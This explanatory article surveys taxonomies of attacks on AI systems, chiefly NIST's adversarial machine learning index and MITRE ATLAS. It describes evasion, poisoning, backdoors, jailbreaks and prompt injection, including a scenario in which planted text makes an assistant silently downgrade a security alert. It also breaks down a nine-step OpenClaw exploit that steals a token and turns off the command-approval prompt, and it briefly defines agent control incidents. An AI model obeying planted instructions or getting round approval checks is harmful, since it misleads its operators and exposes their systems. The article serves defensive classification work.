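# Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems and of malicious uses of AI

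## What threat taxonomies classify, and what they are for

A threat taxonomy is a published scheme that names threats and sorts them into categories by stated criteria. Security specialists have long kept such schemes for ordinary software. Those for AI are newer, and most grew out of adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data and how to defend against them. A machine learning system takes much of its behaviour from patterns in examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. An attacker can therefore change what the system does by tampering with its examples or inputs, without breaking into any computer.

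The best-known schemes come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, and OWASP, an international organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers.

### Attacks on AI and malicious uses of AI

An attack on an AI system makes that system fail, leak information or misbehave. Malicious use means using a working AI system to harm someone else.

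*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a company's AI assistant. The assistant summarises security alerts, looks up background material and recommends an urgency level for each alert. The attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will later look up, without stealing a password or breaching a server. The assistant treats the planted text as an order and downgrades a serious alert, and no human analyst hears of it.

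*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, which does research and audits for Congress, describes a real case of malicious use. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against poorly protected devices, reportedly getting into some of them with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The attacker used AI as a tool, and the victims didn't have to be using AI themselves. The remedies also differ. The company in the first example can limit what its assistant reads and does, while the device owners in the second needed stronger passwords and a second login step, neither of which involves machine learning.

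A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It is an attack on the model's safeguards and often also the first step of a malicious use, so jailbreaks can fall under either category.

### The basic attacks

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, reproduce the standard illustration, a photograph that an image classifier labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The recipe fits on one line:

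x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction, and thousands of negligible changes add up to a large error. Models developed after the early classifiers also have this weakness. Fox and colleagues used a stronger, repeated version of this method to lower the accuracy of two open models that answer questions about pictures.

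In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data, or with the model itself, so that the resulting system misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The attacker has to plant the behaviour and later present the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's most recent final edition, that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature on predictive systems that need control of both training data and later inputs.

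Two further attacks obtain information from a model. In model extraction, the attacker recovers details of the model's design or parameters, typically by sending it queries and studying the answers. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that a neighbour's record was among them would reveal the neighbour's diagnosis.

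Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because applications join trusted instructions and untrusted material into a single stream of text. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or the planted text in the alert example. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

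### Questions for sorting attacks

Most schemes sort these attacks by some combination of three questions: when in the system's life the attack happens, which property it breaks, and what the attacker knows and controls. The properties are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what its owner intends) and availability (people can use the system when they need it). The table gives rough answers, adapted from Vassilev and colleagues.

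| Attack | When | Property broken | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Integrity | Inputs |
| Poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Some training data, or the model |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Mainly integrity | Training data and later inputs |
| Model extraction | In use | Confidentiality of the model | Queries |
| Membership inference | In use | Confidentiality of the training data | Queries |
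| Prompt injection | In use | Any of the three | Text that the model reads |
| Jailbreak | In use | The developer's limits on use | The user's own prompts |

The last row fits the scheme poorly. A jailbroken model does exactly what its user asked, and it may leak nothing and stay online, so NIST gives misuse its own category. Inconsistent vocabulary also causes confusion. Researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to write "privacy" where other security specialists write "confidentiality", and they extend the word to cover the theft of a company's model as well as the exposure of personal data.

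Taxonomies usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as any customer. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls somewhere between the two. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to find out how a defence holds up in the worst case.

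Taxonomies differ depending on what they sort by first. NIST sorts by type of system and then by the attacker's goal, so one method can appear in several places. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts by technical method and lists eleven attack types, each only once.

### Three axes from 2006

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) already contained much of this way of thinking. It was written with spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. It uses "attack" for an act against the learning system and "intrusion" for an act against the computers that system protects, and it classifies every attack along three axes.

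The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the finished system for mistakes or information. The second is specificity, which ranges continuously from targeted (one message, say) to indiscriminate (any message of a broad kind). The third is the security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the system, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

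Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, tried the scheme on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how strongly it points to spam. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of common words. The filter's owner marks them as spam, the filter retrains on them, and everyday words start to count as evidence of spam. The filter then blocks so much legitimate mail that the owner switches it off. On the three axes, the attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. It also needs few emails. When attack emails built from a word list drawn from online discussion groups made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000 messages, the share of legitimate mail the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 47%.

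Changing the attack along one axis makes it a different attack. If the attacker fills the emails with words they guess will appear in one expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, the attack is targeted. If the attacker leaves training alone and disguises the telltale words in a spam email, it is an exploratory integrity attack, or evasion.

Barreno and colleagues also express the axes mathematically, as parts of a game. The defender picks a learning method, the attacker picks how to generate data, and the score is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all the messages the filter then judges, where x is a message, y its true label, f(x) the filter's verdict and C the cost of that verdict to the defender. Influence determines whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the messages that come afterwards. The other two axes affect C. In an availability attack, C is high for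 false alarms, and in an integrity attack, it is high for misses. A targeted attack concentrates the high costs on a few messages, while an indiscriminate one spreads them widely.

In this case, it helps a defender to know where an attack sits in the taxonomy. The Berkeley group built a defence that tests each new training message and rejects it if it makes the filter noticeably worse on a set of known emails. The defence caught every dictionary attack email. Against the targeted attack, it caught 7% of attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the victim's words, and only 25% when the attacker had guessed them all, probably because the damage falls on one future message that may look nothing like the test set. Whether the defence worked depended largely on how specific the attack was, which is a concrete reason to classify attacks. However, this evidence comes from one filter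 and one defence, and the defence made training about a hundred times slower.

The scheme has gaps that later ones had to fill. Its violation axis has no category for confidentiality, although Barreno and colleagues noted that a filter's decision boundary might reveal facts about its training data. The axes also only suit systems that label inputs as harmful or harmless. They don't cover a language model that obeys a planted instruction, because that failure is neither a false alarm nor a miss.

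### Four products under one name

People use the word "taxonomy" for at least four kinds of product, and much confusion comes from judging one kind by the standards of another.

A conceptual hierarchy divides a field from the general to the particular and defines its terms. The main example is NIST's scheme. Its most direct users are people who write standards and guidance, and it helps them decide what a rule should cover and how to word it. The 9 November 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps the hierarchical form and the stated purpose of informing other standards. The draft concentrates on agents (AI systems that take actions through tools in pursuit of a goal), and NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

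Some taxonomies catalogue the steps an attacker takes. MITRE's ATT&CK does this for conventional intrusions, and its ATLAS does it for attacks on AI. An ATT&CK entry describes a technique, lists groups known to use it and suggests how to detect it. Security analysts use these catalogues to decide what to watch for, and testers use them to choose which attacks to imitate. Attackers have used them too. In a June 2026 case described by GAO, someone set AI agents to search security research for new techniques, map them to known cybersecurity frameworks and test them against security products.

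A ranked list, such as OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, helps developers who cannot fix everything decide what to fix first. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise its clarity but find that it gives limited insight into what attackers can do or how the attacks work, a reasonable limitation for a list that has to be short.

A register records individual cases. Some registers list vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could be exploited, and others list incidents, which are events in which something went wrong. The CVE system gives each publicly reported software vulnerability a number, and a separate scoring system rates its severity. For example, CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer, scored 7.5 out of 10. People who respond to security alerts use the CVE number to find out whether their organisation is exposed and how quickly to patch, which they cannot learn from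 a hierarchy. A register does not include flaws that nobody has reported.

### What practitioners lacked in 2020

The clearest early picture of why these products were needed comes from a study by Microsoft staff. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Ten of the 28 worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. At each organisation, they sought to interview the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person in small organisations.

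All 28 called the security of their AI systems important. Only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said of attacks on models: "This looks futuristic." Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits already came hardened against attack. Asked whether they secured their machine learning systems, three organisations said yes and 22 said no, while three government bodies gave no clear answer. (The paper's introduction has 25 of 28 lacking the right tools; its findings section has 22 of 25.)

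Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers to add new attacks on machine learning to MITRE's catalogue, so that analysts could see them beside conventional attacks, and to record individual vulnerabilities in a system like CVE. They admitted that nobody knew how to score such vulnerabilities. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners wanted guidance, but did not test whether a shared scheme would improve security. The sample was also small, left out startups and leaned towards security-conscious organisations in the United States and Europe.

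The organisations also named the attack that would hurt them most. Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six, and adversarial examples like the panda image two. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning led because people remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended in 2016 after users taught it to post offensive messages. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) makes that guess more plausible. It surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how they perceived threats. Awareness was low elsewhere too. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study with 72 participants in which practitioners prioritised functionality and treated security as secondary. Only five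 of the 28 organisations claimed to know the field, so the 2020 votes may reflect which attacks had made the news as much as which ones threatened the voters.

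## The NIST taxonomy, from the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST published the current final edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, on 24 March 2025 and a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. Both are meant to give machine learning researchers and security staff a common set of names. The 2025 edition also introduced identifiers, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, so that people can cite an exact entry.

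### Five ways of sorting an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

They distinguish two types of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. Each type has its own chapter and list of attacks, although some systems belong to both types. A language model, for example, can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

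For predictive AI, the life-cycle stages are training and deployment. During training, the attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. During deployment, the attacker typically alters the model's inputs or sends it queries. Tampering with the model itself, called model poisoning, is most common in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and in the supply chain, where a supplier may pass on a compromised model.

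An attacker may aim to compromise a system's availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the system if it is generative. Some attacks on availability need no more access than a customer has. For example, in an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs chosen to make the model use as much time or power as possible.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for attacks on predictive AI. Four are control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code. The fifth is the ability to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, an attacker might post subtly altered photographs online, which a company then collects and labels correctly. If the photographs still corrupt the model, the attack is "clean-label" poisoning, and a check for wrong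 labels will not find it.

A diagram in the 2025 edition connects attackers' goals to their capabilities. Each goal sits at the centre of a circle, the capabilities used to achieve it form the outer ring, and each attack is linked to the capabilities it requires. A defender can therefore start from what an outsider could control. For example, a company that pays another firm to train its model gives that firm control of the source code, which is one way to plant a backdoor.

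NIST classifies the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Its definition of white-box also covers attackers who know which defences are in place and adapt to them.

NIST's criteria classify the dictionary attack on the SpamBayes filter as an attack on predictive AI, during training, against availability, by someone who controls some training data and knows little about the filter beyond the fact that it scores words. NIST calls this data poisoning. Of the three axes from 2006, influence has become the life-cycle stage, and the security violation has become the attacker's goal, with privacy added. Specificity is no longer an axis and appears only in the names of individual entries, so targeted poisoning has its own identifier, while a targeted evasion attack shares one with an indiscriminate evasion attack. Dropping the axis loses information a defender might want, since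 the success of the Berkeley group's defence depended largely on the attack's specificity.

### The index and its identifiers

The index sorts attacks by system type and then under five headings. In the table below, each number follows the prefix "NISTAML".

| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Model poisoning .011; clean-label poisoning .012; data poisoning .013; energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018 |
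| Integrity violations (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012; clean-label backdoor .021; evasion .022; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; black-box evasion .025; model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; misaligned outputs .027 |
| Privacy compromises (.03) | Model extraction .031; reconstruction .032; membership inference .033; property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; membership inference .033; prompt extraction .035; leaking information from user interactions .036; training data attacks .037; data extraction .038; compromising connected resources .039 |
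| Misuse violations (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
| Supply chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

The two lists contain 36 entries but only 23 different identifiers and 21 different names. The first two digits of an identifier match the heading under which it first appears, and the attack keeps that identifier wherever else it is listed. Prompt injection has the digits for availability even when an attacker uses it to steal data, so readers cannot reliably infer the harm from the identifier.

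The taxonomy also uses different criteria to separate entries under the same heading. Black-box evasion differs from evasion in what the attacker knows, so a black-box evasion attack fits both .022 and .025. Clean-label backdoors differ from backdoor poisoning in whether the attacker controls the labels. The headings are also inconsistent, since four name a goal of the attacker and "supply chain attacks" names the route the attack takes.

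The generative list has no entry for evasion or model extraction. NIST's announcement of the 2025 edition includes evasion among the attacks on generative AI, but the edition's introduction mentions only poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The omission of evasion matters for models that handle both text and images. The attack by Fox and colleagues on two such models is evasion by any ordinary definition, but an analyst recording it would have to use the evasion entry from the predictive list or the vaguer "misaligned outputs".

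The index is also missing the numbers .016 and .017. In June 2025, NIST reported on its publication page an error on page x, which contains the predictive list and the start of the generative one, and left the correction to a later revision.

*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the edition's lead author, gives several reasons for adding the index. It lets people refer to particular attacks and defences, helps companies build products that check compliance, and helps universities plan courses. It could also support an interface through which other software queries the taxonomy. Compliance software needs a rule for choosing between overlapping entries, although the overlap is acceptable for teaching.

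### Counting attacks when categories overlap

Prompt injection appears under four of the five generative AI headings because attackers can use it for four different goals. This can inflate incident counts. Suppose a company records ten prompt injections, of which six leak private data, two corrupt the system's answers, and two do both. Counting by identifier gives ten attacks, but counting by heading gives eight privacy compromises and four integrity violations, a total of twelve, because the two attacks that did both are counted twice.

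Model poisoning has the opposite problem because it has three identifiers: .011 when it harms availability, .026 when it harms integrity and .051 when it comes through the supply chain. If an employee downloads a tampered model that then misreads certain invoices, both .026 and .051 apply, so a count by identifier includes the same event twice. If one company records such an event only as .026 and another only as .051, a search for either identifier will miss the other company's case.

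A reporter can avoid both errors by giving each event its own number, recording the system type, the method and every goal in separate fields, and counting only events. This takes more work than choosing a single label, and the figures are comparable only if other organisations do the same. Totals are simpler with the Japanese guide, which lists each attack type once.

Although the repetition makes counts unreliable, it makes the index more useful for looking things up when planning a defence. A privacy officer reading the privacy row will find prompt injection and backdoor poisoning, which they might otherwise have left to the security team. Someone worried about prompt injection can see that it threatens availability as well as secrets.

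Analysts may also disagree about which attack they have seen. The technology company Cisco separated prompt injection from jailbreaks in the first version of its scheme, but merged them in the second because the distinction was hard to apply. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* predicts that five researchers asked to classify the hardest cases would probably give different answers. That is a practitioner's judgement, and a measured rate of disagreement would be stronger evidence. NIST's index avoids this dispute because it lists jailbreaks under prompt injection, with misuse as the goal.

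The analyst still has to identify the attacker's goal, which NIST defines by what the attacker sought to violate. A log may record what someone typed but not why they typed it. If the attack failed, there may be no damage from which to infer the goal.

### Misuse violations and misaligned outputs

Vassilev defines misuse as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a generative system's owner has placed on its use, such as those meant to prevent harmful output. The category arose because developers added safeguards against harmful uses as models became more capable, which gave attackers a new target.

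This definition is much narrower than malicious use in general because it covers only the breach of a safeguard, whether or not harm follows. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity commits a misuse violation, but a criminal who writes fraudulent emails with a model that has no safeguards does not. In the February 2026 campaign that GAO described, the definition would cover any tricks the attacker used to get past the AI services' safeguards, but not the break-ins themselves.

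The misuse row of the index lists only one attack, prompt injection. Retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing requests also defeats its developer's restrictions, so a company that relied on this row alone would overlook this way of removing safeguards.

Misuse is also easy to misclassify. Vassilev lists it as one of the attacker's goals. But the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives the goals as availability, integrity and privacy in its summary of the 2025 edition, and mentions misuse violations alongside prompt injection and supply chain attacks. NIST's own vocabulary is not entirely settled either. The keywords of the 2025 edition and the 2026 draft include "abuse", which does not appear in the 2025 index.

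NIST lists "misaligned outputs" (.027) once, as an integrity violation in generative AI. Because an integrity violation requires deliberate interference by an adversary, the term probably covers output that serves the attacker's purposes instead of the system's intended ones. This differs from the usual meaning in AI safety research, where "misaligned" describes a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, with no attacker involved.

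On that reading, the entry describes a result, while the entries around it describe methods. If a shopping assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions and then recommends the attacker's product, the method is indirect prompt injection (.015) and the result is a misaligned output (.027). If the attacker had poisoned the training data to get the same recommendation, the method would be different but the result would still be .027. The entry is most useful when an investigator can see that an attacker has manipulated the output but does not yet know how. Once the method is known, .027 adds little beyond the integrity heading and creates another chance to count one attack twice.

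### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST published its first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), as IR 8269 in October 2019. It had one author from NIST and four from MITRE. The comment period ended on 30 January 2020, but in December of that year the NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, was still reviewing the comments. NIST never finalised the draft. On 8 March 2023, it declared the draft obsolete and released a replacement draft.

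The new draft had different authors and a new number, AI 100-2. Its title now included "attacks and mitigations", which made defences an explicit part of the subject. It was open for comment until 30 September 2023. Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’* that NIST had chosen the long period to encourage public participation.

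The final version appeared in January 2024. Its official number, AI 100-2e2023, contains the previous year, so "2023 edition" and "2024 edition" may refer to the same document. This edition already used the hierarchy that NIST has kept since: type of machine learning, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covered language models and chatbots, but in its news release NIST illustrated it with an older kind of attack, in which stray road markings cause a driverless car to veer towards oncoming traffic. NIST also warned in the release that developers had no foolproof defence.

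In March 2025, NIST kept the hierarchy but revised its contents. NIST lists two changes, the new index and a restructured section on generative AI that reflects recent technology and how businesses use it. Vassilev's slides also list agents, supply chain attacks and collections of test data for measuring weaknesses.

The case for paying more attention to supply chains is that many AI projects now begin with a model that someone else has published, because few organisations own all the data needed to train a large model and few can build one at all. According to Vassilev, an attacker needs to poison only about 0.001% of the training data to cause failures, or about ten documents in every million.

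Agents received much less space, with a section of less than a page in the 2025 edition, and Vassilev described security research on them as being at an early stage. The closest entry for them in the index is "compromising connected resources" (.039), which appears only under privacy. If an attacker tricked an agent into leaking a customer's file, an analyst could record that quite precisely. If the agent deleted the file instead, the analyst would have to enter a general prompt injection against integrity or availability, which wouldn't show that the agent had acted through a tool.

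### The November 2026 draft

The latest draft fills that gap with a second index, for attacks on agents. According to NIST's bulletin, this index and the general one are meant to help readers navigate the document and cite particular entries.

Vassilev's slides explain why agents need separate treatment. An agent relies on a generative model to plan and act, so it inherits that model's weaknesses, including direct and indirect prompt injection. Its tools make those weaknesses more dangerous, because an attacker who takes over an agent may be able to run code of their choice or steal data from the systems the agent can reach. Agents also come with extra components from outside suppliers, any of which could be compromised. In 2025, NIST was already working on these threats with OWASP's generative AI security project.

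An email that hijacks an agent is an attack on both a language model and the agent built around it. Because there are two indexes, a report needs to state which one it uses. An organisation that has logged attacks under the 2025 identifiers will also need to check those identifiers against the final version before comparing one year with the next.

The November 2026 draft has a new number, SP 2400-102, and refers to "SI systems", in line with the federal change of terminology from "AI" to "SI". NIST's summary of the draft lists the same types of machine learning, life-cycle stages and attacker characteristics as its summary of the 2025 edition. Across three editions, NIST has kept the same underlying questions and mostly changed the entries and how they are grouped into lists.

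NIST had planned to update the taxonomy every year, but almost 15 months passed between the first two final editions, and the 2026 draft came more than 19 months after the second. The public has under six weeks to respond to the current draft (until 18 December), compared with more than six months in 2023.

### Who writes the taxonomy, and on what evidence

The NIST taxonomy draws on published literature, discussions with experts in adversarial machine learning and its authors' own research. The text is revised after public comment, and the 2025 edition calls the comments and suggested references essential to improving it.

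NIST has shared authorship with other institutions since the 2023 draft replaced the first one. The news site The Decoder attributed an earlier edition to NIST, Northeastern University and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. The 2025 edition added authors from the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute. Its two industry authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, were by then at Cisco. The 2026 draft lists five authors: Apostol Vassilev and Maia Hamin of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern, Xander Davies of the UK institute, and Fordyce, who is now at the AI voice company ElevenLabs.

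Companies that defend AI systems see attacks that academics may not, but they also benefit when customers worry about those attacks. Robust Intelligence publicised its co-authorship in a post for security leaders, alongside a survey in which 48% of chief information security officers called AI security their most acute problem. The university and government authors and the public comment period provide some balance.

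NIST set out to cover the attacks that are most widely studied and currently effective, in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. The level of detail therefore follows researchers' interests. Nine of the 16 entries for predictive AI are forms of poisoning or backdoor attack, because researchers have divided that subject finely. The number of entries does not show how often criminals poison models, so an organisation deciding where to spend money would also need incident records.

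The advice on defences has limits too. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no one has proved the widely used machine learning algorithms secure, as cryptographers have done for some of their methods under stated conditions. Most defences are in the taxonomy because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them. This is one reason NIST keeps revising the document. A mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced in June also supports continuous monitoring and updating.

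### What the taxonomy leaves out

The taxonomy is voluntary. The 2025 edition states that it creates no legal requirement and offers no legal defence. It also does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system is for.

NIST does not claim its taxonomy is exhaustive either, and presents its definitions as a starting point. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites this limit in arguing for a single, more comprehensive scheme. The limit is real, but Cisco was also arguing for its own framework.

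The taxonomy excludes failures that don't involve an adversary. Vassilev separates deliberate attacks from what he calls inherent risks, such as errors and made-up answers. The taxonomy has an entry for an attacker planting a wrong dosage in a document that a medical chatbot reads, but not for the chatbot inventing a dosage on its own. The same rule excludes control incidents, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines as significant actions by an agent that breach its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker.

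NIST also leaves conventional attacks on the computers that run AI to older cybersecurity taxonomies. This distinction is hard to apply to downloaded models. Model files in several common formats can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads them, and the CVE register lists such flaws. Security tools can search for hidden code, but Vassilev considers it meaningless to scan the model's parameters, because no one can tell from the numbers alone how the model will behave. The 2025 edition gives malicious code from suppliers as an example of model poisoning, although hidden code also looks like a conventional attack. Two analysts could reasonably record the same file differently, one as a software vulnerability with a CVE number and the other as model poisoning (NISTAML.051).

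## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of the steps in an attack

NIST classifies attacks in a hierarchy. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) breaks an attack into steps and gives each step its own entry. An analyst who finds planted instructions in a company's email can use ATLAS to look up what attackers tend to do before and after planting them.

### Tactics, techniques and the matrix

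MITRE copied the structure of ATLAS from ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. In both catalogues, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The matrix is a table with one column for each tactic, ordered roughly from early preparations to final damage. Each column lists the techniques for that tactic. For example, the tactic "Exfiltration" means getting stolen data out. One of its techniques is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in which the attacker gets an agent to send the data out, perhaps through its email tool.

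Some techniques have sub-techniques. "AI Agent Context Poisoning", for example, means planting material that influences an agent's later behaviour. Its two sub-techniques are poisoning the agent's memory, which affects future conversations, and poisoning a single conversation thread.

MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics in the first ATLAS release directly from ATT&CK, according to its release notes, *June 2021* (2021). The two tactics specific to AI are now called "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging". The first covers ways of reaching a model, such as signing up as a customer. The second covers preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by building a substitute to practice on.

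ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines a mitigation as a security concept or class of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. One example is an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and datasets inside a product so that a buyer can spot a compromised component. A case study describes how one attack unfolded and assigns each step to a technique.

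NIST's index lists prompt injection under four headings, one for each goal. ATLAS avoids this problem by splitting attacks into steps. If an attacker uses prompt injection to steal something, ATLAS treats the injection and the theft as separate steps, and a single record can include both. But someone has to reconstruct the sequence first, and a company that noticed only the theft may never learn how the attack began.

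### One click on a link, in nine steps

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can use their files, accounts and programs. In early 2026, a security researcher showed that an attacker could take over a computer running it if the owner clicked one link. MITRE's case study (AML.CS0050) divides the attack into nine steps. The account below follows PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, a copy of MITRE's record.

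| Step | What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher wrote a malicious script | Resource Development |
| 2 | The researcher prepared a web page to deliver it | Resource Development |
| 3 | The victim clicked the link, and the script ran in the victim's browser | Execution |
| 4 | The script opened OpenClaw's control page in the background and made it send its access token to the researcher | Credential Access |
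| 5 | The script got around a restriction that blocks connections from outside the victim's computer | Defense Evasion |
| 6 | The script logged in to OpenClaw with the stolen token | Privilege Escalation |
| 7 | The script switched off the setting that asks the user to approve dangerous commands | Defense Evasion |
| 8 | The script made OpenClaw run commands directly on the computer instead of in a sealed-off area | Privilege Escalation |
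| 9 | The researcher could now run commands on the victim's machine | Execution |

Several tactics occur twice, so an attack does not have to follow the order of the matrix's columns. The breakdown also shows several places where a defender could intervene. The attack would have failed at step 4 if OpenClaw had checked where it was sending its token, or at step 7 if changing the approval setting had required the user's approval.

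The flaw (CVE-2026-25253) was in the ordinary software around OpenClaw's language model, and none of these steps involves fooling the model itself. Unlike NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS includes such attacks, because attackers treat the model and the software around it as one target.

### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE published with 11 other organisations, including IBM, Nvidia, Airbus and the University of Toronto. The matrix put into practice what Siva Kumar and colleagues had proposed after their interviews. MITRE's project page, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, lists Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, among the contributors. Anderson later co-wrote the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy.

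The catalogue imitates ATT&CK's layout because security analysts already knew it and would not have to learn another, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). A catalogue of steps also suits habits that Microsoft had noticed in attackers. Those who steal a model tend to use it to work out how to evade the original. Attackers also combine attacks on machine learning with ordinary methods, such as fraudulent emails and moving from one computer to the next inside a network.

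MITRE's first case studies included the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, an evasion attack on the email security company Proofpoint, a replication of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and a misconfiguration at the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

The partners promoted the matrix with a forecast from the consultancy Gartner. Microsoft quoted Gartner as predicting that, through 2022, 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. On the project's page, MITRE broadened this to 30% of all cyberattacks, as did Eidson in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. But Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, told MITRE's interviewer in 2020 that people often overstated the risks of AI, and repeated a power-industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries.

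Version 2.0 followed in 2021 with a new name and more contributors, including the security companies McAfee and Palo Alto Networks. Christina Liaghati of MITRE told Eidson that the matrix "needed a stronger name" for more people to adopt it.

### From 30 techniques to 101

MITRE publishes counts with its releases. The catalogue had 30 techniques in June 2021, and MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) records two more case studies but no new techniques. The catalogue had grown to 66 techniques by September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The figures for February 2026 come from *MITRE ATLAS*, a secondary reference page. MITRE's data file dated 27 May 2026 lists 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026).

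| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 | MITRE |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | *MITRE ATLAS* |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | – | MITRE |

Secondary sources give inconsistent totals. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security company's guide, gives 84 techniques for November 2025 and reports further additions in February, so one of the two pages probably has the wrong month or total. EC-Council, which trains security staff, counts 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies in the 2026 catalogue. The 170 probably combines the 101 techniques in MITRE's file with 69 sub-techniques. MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so the totals will probably be higher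 by December 2026.

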